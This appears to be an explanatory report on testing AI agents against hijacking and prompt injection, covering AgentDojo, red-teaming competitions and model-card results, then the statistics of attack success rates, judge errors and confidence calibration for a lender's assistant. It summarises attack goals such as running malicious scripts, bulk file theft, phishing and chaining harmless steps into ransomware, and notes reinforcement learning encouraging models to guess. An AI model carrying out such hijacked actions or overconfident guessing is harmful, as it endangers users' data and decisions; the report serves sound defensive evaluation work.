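The US government used AgentDojo to show how quickly a fixed test goes out of date. In January 2025, the AI safety institute at NIST, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest of AgentDojo's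 own attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting.

CAISI also fixed bugs in the test and added more serious goals, including running a program from an untrusted address, copying a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. Across five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, but success rates varied widely between goals. Running a malicious script often worked and could give the attacker control of the computer. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often but would do great harm. The lender should likewise report the success rate for "marks income as verified" separately from the rate for "sends a harmless email".

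### Results for the models of 2026

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, at 0.5%, but it still failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

The competitors saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers usually don't, so the paper calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable a model is in a single turn. That claim is too strong, because a better attacker might succeed more often with the same information. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a different set of scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack broke Opus 4.5 in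 4.7% of cases, and 100 attempts broke it in 63%.

The competition also showed that attacks found on a strong model make a better stored test set than attacks found on a weak one. The team took a selection of successful attacks and reran each on models other than the one it had first broken. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who uses attacks collected on a weak model will therefore overestimate a strong model's robustness.

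Anthropic's card for Opus 5 uses four kinds of attack. The first is a set of 1,130 stored attacks from a later round of the competition, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the rival models itself through their public services, which may or may not have had extra safeguards, and it tested its own models without any. The other three results, all with the model reasoning before it acts, are:

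| Setting and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: an automated attacker tuned on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen: an automated attacker tuned on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing: attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

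The automated attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan product that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. In the coding test, Shade trained on earlier models, so part of the fall from the 7.03% of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 could simply be because old attacks don't carry over. In the screen-use test, Shade trained directly on the test scenarios, and the success rate still fell by a similar amount, from 7.14% to 0.54%, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. Progress during 2026 was fast. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a screen-based test in February broke Claude Opus 4.6 78.6% of the time, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards.

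The browser result led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is mostly due to the safeguards, which include a probe that inspects material before the model acts on it and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Claude Mythos 5 failed on 29.7% of attempts without them but, like Opus 5, on none with them. Zero failures in 129 scenarios also does not prove immunity. If the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, an attacker might still be able to break about 2% of them.

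Google's own researchers got a less reassuring result for its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. Recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1% of the stored competition attacks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked several models with their swarm of agents, using 100 new scenarios and turning off the Gemini models' external defences. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

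| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have found almost nothing wrong with Gemini 4 Argon. Attacks also worked better when the attacker could learn between scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to the stronger attacker was 34% when the swarm used a fixed list of strategies, but only 5% when the swarm started with no stored strategies and saved each one that worked.

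These goals were harmless, so the results don't show that the same attacks could make Gemini steal data. The researchers argue that an attacker can build a harmful sequence from harmless steps, because listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine but together amount to ransomware. They did not test such sequences.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can run AgentDojo, attack an open-weight model or query a commercial one. Gray Swan has published the software for its competition scenarios, so outsiders can also try their own attacks on any model in those scenarios. But it has released only 95 of the successful attacks, all against Qwen, and none of these worked on a closed model. Developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Only UK AISI and CAISI receive the full data, which CAISI plans to use in its security tests, according to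 its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Outsiders can't reproduce most of the figures in a developer's report because they don't have the attacks or the trained attacker. They also usually can't switch off a commercial system's safeguards to measure how much of its robustness comes from the model itself. Kurakin and colleagues write that most teams keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse, and that the only public one they could rerun succeeded in just 2 of 80 scenarios, even against an older Gemini model.

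There is good reason to keep working attacks secret, because criminals could use them. Readers can still ask a developer who or what attacked the model, how many attempts were allowed, which safeguards were in place and what counted as success. Anthropic's card gives most of this information. An institute that holds the attacks could confirm the reported numbers without publishing the attacks.

### Raising the attacker's cost

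Many developers argue that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to use several layers of protection to make attacks much harder and more expensive. Anthropic adds that real attackers don't know the exact system they face, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Even Nasr and colleagues, who found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

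The argument is reasonable, and the browser results support it up to a point, but its weakness is that it assumes the layers fail independently. If they did, and a probe and a classifier each missed 10% of attacks, only 1% should get past both. But an adaptive attacker searches for the attacks that get past both rather than picking at random, and a few may be enough. Anthropic's card does not describe attackers who tuned the browser attacks against the two safeguards together, so the zero is little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against them.

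To support the argument, a developer would have to measure how much time and money an attack takes. It could hire experts, explain every layer to them and record how many hours each needs to achieve a first confirmed success. It should record an expert who has not succeeded after 40 hours as "more than 40 hours", because dropping the failures would make the defence look weaker than it is. Repeating the test with one layer switched off would show how much work that layer adds for attackers. The developer should also report what the experts spent on computing.

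Testers then have to compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's gain. If the experts need 40 hours at €100 an hour, a working attack on the lender's assistant costs €4,000. That won't deter someone who can use the attack to get a €10,000 loan. If the same hidden text works on 20 applications before the lender notices, the attack would have to cost more than €200,000 to be unprofitable. The time a defender takes to notice and block an attack therefore matters as much as the time experts need to create it.

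The published figures fall far short of this. Anthropic's card counts attempts, and Kurakin's report counts queries. The prize money in Dziemian's competition was less than $5 per successful attack, but that leaves out the participants' unpaid hours. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attacks became harder to find as the competition went on.

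Better evidence could come from tests of complete products. Gray Swan's competition now recurs every few months, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate three-week contest that offered large prizes for injections against agents as companies deploy them. If the organisers logged participants' hours as well as their successes, they could estimate how long a successful attack on a fully protected system takes.

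## Turning attack outcomes into a comparable rate

In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. Both figures are attack success rates. Comparing the per-attempt rate for one model with the per-scenario rate for another would show a nearly sixtyfold difference even if both models had these same results.

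*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, but the paper finds comparisons of that kind in well-known work on jailbreaks.

### Different goals and different rules

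A 2023 paper reported that a new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. The new attack collected 392 answers to each harmful request and needed only one success, while GCG got only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

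Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using no attack but turning up the randomness of its answers. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a new attack should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

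The rule for combining attempts can change the result even when the outcomes are identical. Suppose a tester has three attack prompts, and each works on a different third of the goals. The attack success rate is 100% if one success per goal is enough, 33% for the best single prompt, and 0% if all three must work. Each rule suits a different question. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest rule to measure whether an attack works reliably. A rule's name may not identify it, since Chouldechova's team found two papers that use "Top-1" for different rules.

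The goals also have to be things the system should refuse, but the 160 requests included "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova's team judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Comparing types of harm is also risky, because one set of requests may be harder to refuse than another. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) recommends scoring each type separately. Some tests count copying protected text as a failure, although some models were never designed to refuse it.

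### What repetition does to the rate

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* at 2%, this comes to 64% over 50 attempts. But a system can also have a 2% rate on one attempt because the attack always succeeds on 2% of goals and never on the rest, and then more attempts don't raise the rate. The table compares these two systems with a third, in which each attempt has a 4% chance of success for half the goals and no chance for the other half.

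| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 2% chance | 2% of goals always fall | Half have a 4% chance, half none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these systems. Real systems tend to fall between the first two columns. If each of Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios had had the same independent 0.56% chance of being broken on every attempt, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of them instead of 13. Attacks on CAISI's five hijacking goals had an average success rate of 57% with one attempt. If every combination of task and goal had had the same independent chance on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised that rate to almost 100%. It reached only 80%, so some combinations must have been much harder to break than others.

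A report therefore needs results for each goal and a curve of success against the number of attempts. Which of two attacks is more successful can depend on how many attempts are made. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. An attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

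Running thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues extrapolate from a smaller number, *n*:

$$\text{rate}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{rate}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They estimate α from how much the chance of success varies between goals, and it is small when many goals have a chance close to zero. If attacks achieve 40% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 76% within 1,000. When they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from data on 100, they were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. However, the formula approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it can't represent goals that attacks never achieve. It also assumes independent attempts, whereas an adaptive attacker learns from each failure.

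### Judges that change the ranking

Every rate depends on a judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides that an attempt succeeded.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open-weight models and scored the answers with two judges. One counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The other, the language model Phi-4, labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

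| Model | Phrase list | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable model according to the phrase list and the least vulnerable if only fully harmful answers count as successful attacks. Much of the difference arises because the list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals such as "I can't" when the model used a curly one. At least 49 of the responses counted as successful attacks on this model were refusals of that kind, and counting them as refusals lowers its rate from 40.8% to 21.2%.

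Phi-4's judgments may also be wrong. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated them against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge matters, but it doesn't establish which model is safest.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

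To correct a rate, the tester has people label a sample of outcomes and compares their labels with the judge's. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is θ, the judge will on average report TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

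$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

If the judge labels 12% of attempts as successes, and it has a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%, the true success rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would correctly label 74 of the 82 real successes and mislabel 46 failures as successes, for a total of 120.

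The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for this. If the tester labelled 100 successes and 100 failures, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1.5% to 12.8%. With 1,000 labelled failures instead of 100, it would narrow to between 5.5% and 11.3%. Most attempts fail, so the false-positive rate matters most, and most of the labels should go towards estimating it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With a true-positive rate of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

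**Errors differ between systems.** Lee's method still works if the labelled sample contains a different share of successes from the test, but it assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error in both. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when this assumption fails. In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. It still reports 46% for one, where it mostly misses successes, and 60% for the other, where it mostly counts failures as successes. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. The tester should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

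*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their error rate on a whole test would probably be lower, because people had labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, and those are easy to recognise. But the flagged answers determine the attack success rate. Taking a vote among judges is not a reliable solution, because for some types of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

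**False positives accumulate over attempts.** If a judge independently mistakes 5% of failed attacks for successes, a system that resists every attack has a 92% chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts. Even at 1%, the chance is 39%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. Applying the formula to the final rate would require error rates measured for whole sets of 50 attempts. Having people confirm at least one success for every goal counted as broken is usually simpler. Nasr's team did this by checking every success by hand.

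Judges also miss real successes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of harmful answers could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of them. If a judge flags nothing, the correction can't recover the true rate, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that only independent human labels can put a limit on it. In that case, the tester has to label a sample of the outcomes that the judge marked as failures.

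### Small samples and zero successes

An observed rate of 5% could be one success in 20 or 50 in 1,000, and the second is much stronger evidence. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples and rates near zero, shows how much stronger. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* independent tests, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

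If no attack succeeds in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. It holds because, with a true success rate of *p*, the probability of no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. No successes in 300 tests therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%.

| Independent tests | Upper limit if none succeeds | Interval if 5% succeed |
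|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.1% to 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

The lender's pass mark allows an attacker with 1,000 queries to succeed on at most 5% of goals. If the lender tests 300 goals and the attacker succeeds on 15, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be 8%. For the whole confidence interval to lie below 5%, the attacker can succeed on no more than seven goals.

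The number of independent tests is often smaller than the number of attempts. Thirty attempts on each of ten goals make 300 attempts, but only ten goals are tested. If every attempt fails, the upper limit for the share of similar goals that would be achieved within 30 attempts is 26%. The limit also depends on the judge. If the judge detects only one in five real successes, a true success rate of about 5% is compatible with no flags in 300 tests.

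Above all, the limit covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so how the tester chose the attacks matters at least as much as the sample size. If one prompt in 10,000 breaks a system, 300 random prompts will probably all fail. The upper limit of 1% will be correct for random prompts, but an attacker who finds the prompt that works can reuse it every time. In CAISI's test, more runs of the stored attack would have narrowed the interval around 11% but would not have revealed the 81% rate that a new attack achieved.

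### The cost of the defence

An attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the defence's side effects, which are mainly wrongly refused requests for a language model and lost accuracy on ordinary inputs for a classifier.

Niloy and Rahaman tested four defences on two of their models. The best was a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them. It lowered the attack success rate, as measured with the faulty phrase list, from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on the other. They did not measure how many harmless requests it made the models refuse. The other three defences blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, the true rate of wrongly blocked requests could be as high as 26%, which would be intolerable in most products.

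Even a low rate of wrongly refused requests matters, because honest users usually far outnumber attackers. Suppose the lender's assistant receives 2,000 legitimate requests and ten attacks a day. A defence that lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 10% prevents four successful attacks a day. If it also refuses 5% of legitimate requests, it turns away 100 of them. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack does. The tester should measure both rates at the same filter setting, because a stricter filter usually blocks more attacks but also refuses more legitimate requests.

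### What a report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that readers often can't tell how a published rate was calculated, and that nobody can correct it later unless the testers recorded the results in detail. The entries below, from a test of the lender's assistant, are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | 300 different applications, each with planted text meant to make the assistant mark the income as verified |
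| Attacker | An automated search that knows the defence and revises its text after each failure |
| Attempts and rule | Up to 50 per application, and one success is enough |
| Curve | 2% of goals after one attempt, 9% after 10 and 14% after 50, with the outcome of every attempt in a file |
| Judge | A program that checks the database; people confirmed all 42 successes and found no missed ones in 200 failed attempts |
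| Interval | 10.5% to 18.4% after 50 attempts, for this attacker only |
| Cost of the defence | The assistant fails on 12 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, compared with 3 without the defence |

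## Measuring calibration before any attack

The lender's 90% threshold for automatic decisions works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. The tester should measure calibration first on ordinary inputs and then on degraded ones. These measurements also provide a baseline for attacks that target the confidence itself.

### Where the confidence number comes from

A classifier's class probabilities are one source of confidence, and a language model offers three more:

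| Source | How the tester gets a number | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Take the highest softmax probability | The classifier's probabilities |
| Token probabilities | Take the probability of the token that carries the answer, such as "yes" | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Ask ten times; if eight answers match, the confidence is 0.8 | Answers only |
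| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Answers only |

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities and notes that many commercial services return them. If a service doesn't, only the last two sources remain. Measuring agreement takes ten times as many queries, and in free text the tester has to group answers that mean the same thing. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may give ten different correct answers.

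How well calibrated a model is can depend on which of these sources its confidence comes from, so a report has to state which one it used. An outsider testing the lender's system has access to none of them, because the system returns only "grant", "refuse" or "refer". The outsider can still count how many automatic decisions turn out wrong.

### The reliability diagram and three scores

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so testers usually plot the distribution of confidence next to it.

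Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and $n$ is the total. With 100 predictions in two bins, the calculation looks like this:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
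|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. The less confident answers contribute most of it, although there are fewer of them.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

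At a confidence of 0.95, the Brier score assigns a penalty of 0.0025 to a right answer and 0.9025 to a wrong one. The average over the 100 predictions is 0.172. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the score has more than one version. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compares the probabilities of all classes with the outcome and divides by the number of classes.

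Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, proposed another measure without bins, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error. The tester sorts the predictions from least to most confident and keeps two running totals, one of right answers and one of confidence. The KS error is the largest gap between them, divided by the number of predictions:

$$\text{KS} = \max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{n}\Big|\sum_{i:\,c_i\le\sigma}(o_i-c_i)\Big|$$

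In the example, 28 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 should be right, but only 20 are, a gap of 0.08 when divided by all 100 predictions. After all 100, the expected total is 85 right answers and the actual total is 74, a gap of 0.11. The KS error equals the ECE here because the model is overconfident at both levels. Gupta and colleagues show that the KS error equals the exact expected gap between confidence and accuracy whenever a model is overconfident at every level or underconfident at every level.

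### How ECE misleads

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example, restated here in terms of loans. Every applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, but a model predicts 35% for half of them and 65% for the other half, so every prediction is off by 15 points. With three equal bins, all the predictions fall in the middle one, where the average prediction is 50% and half the applicants repay, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, the two groups separate and the ECE is 0.15. The KS error is 0.075, because the gap that builds up over the first half of the predictions closes over the second.

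Using many narrow bins reduces cancellation, but each bin then holds fewer answers, and chance errors inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.8, eight are right on average, but in a given test it may be six or nine. The gap between accuracy and confidence averages about 0.10. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance errors don't cancel across bins. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average gap falls to about 0.01.

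*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured this bias in simulations where the true error was known. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, found the same kind of noise in a related measure, the largest calibration gap in any group of cases. They simulated cases whose exact probabilities they could compute, and even a predictor that stated those probabilities got a positive error at every sample size they tried.

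A tester can estimate how much of an ECE is noise by simulating a perfectly calibrated model. A program draws a random outcome for each prediction, using the stated confidence as the chance of being right, and computes the ECE of the simulated outcomes. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what ECE to expect from chance alone. If the lender's model scores 0.03 and most of the simulated values fall between 0.02 and 0.04, this test gives no evidence of miscalibration.

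*V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a second model trained to predict the outcome from the first model's probabilities. For the ordinary absolute gap, its estimate is unbiased if the second model correctly learns where those probabilities are too high and where they are too low, so the result depends on how well the second model is trained. Whatever the method, two ECE figures are comparable only if they come from the same binning and similar sample sizes.

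### Choosing which cases to refer

A more serious flaw would remain even with unlimited data. The model in the worked example gave 74 right answers out of 100. Suppose it gave the same answers but stated a confidence of 0.74 in each.

| | Original confidence | Always 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 |
| KS error | 0.11 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.192 |
| Accepted at a threshold of 0.90 | 60 answers, 10% wrong | None |
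| Accepted at a threshold of 0.70 | 100 answers, 26% wrong | 100 answers, 26% wrong |

The second version is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check, because its confidence doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Similarly, 21.1% of companies default in the simulated credit-risk task that Dai and colleagues built, so a model that assigns every company a 21.1% probability of default is calibrated without using any information about them.

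The Brier score does penalise this. It splits into three parts: how uncertain the outcomes are overall (0.192 here), minus how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.038), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.018). The constant model avoids the miscalibration penalty but gets no reduction for separation. But a change in the total doesn't show which part changed, so testers should report the parts too.

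For a system that refers doubtful cases to people, the most direct measure is the error rate among the cases it accepts:

$$\text{error above } \tau = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence} \geq \tau}{\text{all answers with confidence} \geq \tau}$$

The lender's threshold τ is 0.90. Its model decides 6,000 of 10,000 applications automatically and gets 300 of them wrong, so the error rate above the threshold is 5%. This rate has to be reported with the share decided automatically, 60%, just as the lender's pass mark limits referrals. A strict threshold leaves fewer automatic decisions, which makes the error estimate less precise. With two errors in 100 such decisions, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

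This measure gives little indication of whether predictions made with 97% confidence are correct 97% of the time. That doesn't matter if the lender only compares the confidence with a threshold. If the lender also used it as a probability to set interest rates, the model would need to be well calibrated over the whole range.

If the operator hasn't yet chosen a threshold, the tester can plot the error rate against the share of cases accepted. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this curve in a score that is 0 if the confidence is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 if it ranks them perfectly. The paper compares 16 ways of getting confidence from five language models, including GPT-4.1. On questions with a single right answer, the confidence that models stated scored 0.61 on average, ahead of every method based only on agreement. When several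 answers were acceptable, its score fell to 0.26. All 16 methods also did worse when the test included ambiguous questions, which the model should have asked the user to clarify. A test that contains only clear questions will therefore overestimate how well a confidence score works in a product where people ask vague ones.

### Temperature scaling and degraded inputs

The standard repair for an overconfident classifier dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues divided all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

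$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at *T* = 1 and 0.51 at *T* = 2. Changing *T* never changes the order of the classes, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the correct labels the highest probability on held-out examples, which must be separate from the test set.

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on the 110-layer image network mentioned earlier. A more flexible method, which fitted thousands of numbers instead of one, overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

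For the lender, a temperature of 1.5 would turn a confidence of 0.95 into 0.88, and the application would go to staff instead of being decided automatically. But with two classes, temperature scaling leaves the ranking of applications by confidence unchanged, so it has the same effect on referrals as moving the threshold and doesn't help separate good decisions from bad ones.

It also assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out examples. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 16 types of image corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich, each at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the networks' accuracy fell and their ECE rose. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low on clean and slightly corrupted images, but the ECE still rose significantly with severity. The most reliable method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained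 from different random starting points. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

One of their experiments is closer to the lender's problem. A model predicted clicks on advertisements from a table with 13 numerical and 26 categorical fields, and the team replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones. On the altered data, temperature scaling made the model's probabilities worse, as measured by the Brier score.

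These networks are old, and newer ones may hold up better, but the experiment is easy to repeat on any system. The lender should set *T* on ordinary applications, keep it fixed, and measure ECE and the error above the threshold at every severity in its test matrix. Refitting *T* for each severity would test a system the lender doesn't have, because the severity is unknown in deployment. If the model stays calibrated when fields go missing, it becomes less confident and refers more cases, which the lender can see and plan for. Otherwise, it will keep granting loans at 90% confidence when perhaps only 80% of those decisions are right.

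### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

Many current language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this rule encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. The rule also does nothing to make their confidence accurate.

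Yaldiz and colleagues compared this training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns directly from the correct answers. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on 500 examples per task and took the probability of the answer token as the confidence. The table gives accuracy and ECE for the largest, with eight billion parameters:

| Training | Common-sense questions | Content moderation | Moderation data not used in training |
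|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 80.5%, ECE 16.8% | 81.8%, ECE 17.3% | 83.6%, ECE 15.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3%, ECE 6.0% | 88.1%, ECE 3.9% | 86.8%, ECE 6.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8%, ECE 14.8% | 88.8%, ECE 10.7% | 86.2%, ECE 13.5% |

The paper says that reinforcement learning "produces extremely overconfident models", but its own figures support a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning failed to repair overconfidence the released models already had. In all 12 combinations of model size and dataset, ECE was lower after reinforcement learning than before. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of that drop to higher accuracy, because the confidence itself stayed close to 1. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since only the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before answering.

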